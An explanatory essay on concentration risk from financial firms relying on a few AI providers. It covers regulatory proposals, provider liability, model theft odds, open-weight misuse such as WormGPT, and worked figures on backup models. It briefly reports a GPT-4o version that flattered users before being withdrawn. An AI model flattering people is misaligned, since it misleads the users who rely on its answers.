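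Cecchetti and colleagues summarise a December 2025 report that they wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. They consider it most urgent to adjust the capital and cash that banks must hold, because AI could speed up bank runs and make cyberattacks more frequent. They also propose that:

- funds should tell investors when AI determines their strategy;
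- central banks should consider whether they can lend quickly enough, and to enough kinds of firm, in a faster crisis;
- supervisors should have the staff and computers to build AI tools of their own, and share resources across countries.

The paper also suggests that AI providers may need "skin in the game", so that they lose money if their systems cause harm. Shipowners pose a similar problem because they pay for only part of the damage their ships do. The proposal would first require clear rules on who is legally responsible when AI contributes to harm. Providers or their customers might then buy insurance, but the paper warns that this could concentrate the risk in a few insurers.

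Most of these proposals would help the financial system survive a shared failure but would not make the failure itself smaller. The note also calls for a review of competition policy, which could reduce the number of banks that rely on each model, but it gives no specific measures. A November 2026 paper from the British trade association techUK examines how a wider choice of AI and cloud suppliers could help financial firms grow, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

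Supervision may even increase concentration. Banks could see the designated suppliers as the safe choice, and large companies can more easily afford to comply with the rules. Clearing houses similarly became larger and more important as governments made them safer.

### The case for a few large providers

A large provider can correct a fault for all its users at once. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users about five days after releasing it. If 1,000 organisations had each run their own copy and taken 60 days on average to install a correction, the average user would have had the faulty version for 12 times as long. Assuming harm adds up across users and days, the separate copies would do less total harm only if each were less than a twelfth as likely to have the fault.

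Having more developers also creates more targets for thieves. Suppose one stolen model would be enough to help criminals carry out a disastrous attack, and each developer has a 2% chance each year of having its model stolen. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% a year. With 50 it is about 64%, and small developers would probably have weaker security than large ones. Adding independent developers makes it less likely that all of them fail together but more likely that at least one does, so it increases the expected loss when a single failure is enough to cause the full harm.

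Competition can weaken safeguards too, as it did among clearing houses for swaps. AI developers competing for customers have a similar reason to shorten their safety tests.

Nobody can recall or switch off an open-weight model once it is released, which makes it a good fallback but also useful to attackers. In 2023 criminals sold a tool called WormGPT for writing fraudulent emails, reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. Attackers misuse closed models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and ban their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model could have done neither if the attackers had run it on their own machines.

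Even a less reliable alternative can reduce expected harm, depending on how much worse large failures are than small ones. Suppose an alternative model is three times as likely as the main one to have a serious fault in a given year, and the two models' faults are independent. If a share s of users moves to the alternative, expected harm changes by this factor, where a is the exponent from the worked example at the start:

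Expected harm compared with using only the main model = (1 − s)^a + 3s^a

| Share of users on the alternative | Harm adds up (a = 1) | Harm grows with the square (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If harm is proportional to the number of users affected, every user who moves to the less reliable model raises expected harm. If harm grows with the square of that number, moving a quarter of users reduces expected harm by 25%, but an even split leaves it unchanged. Any faults the two models share would affect everyone however users are divided, so the real benefit is smaller than the table shows.

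A backup model that companies use only during outages adds few harmful mistakes. Even if it makes them at three times the main model's rate, using it for about 39 hours a year raises the total by less than 1%. But a company has to notice a failure before it can switch. Outages are obvious, but the flattery in one version of GPT-4o was harder to recognize as a fault because many people liked it. A second model helps with faults like that only if some people already use it or somebody regularly compares its answers with the main model's.
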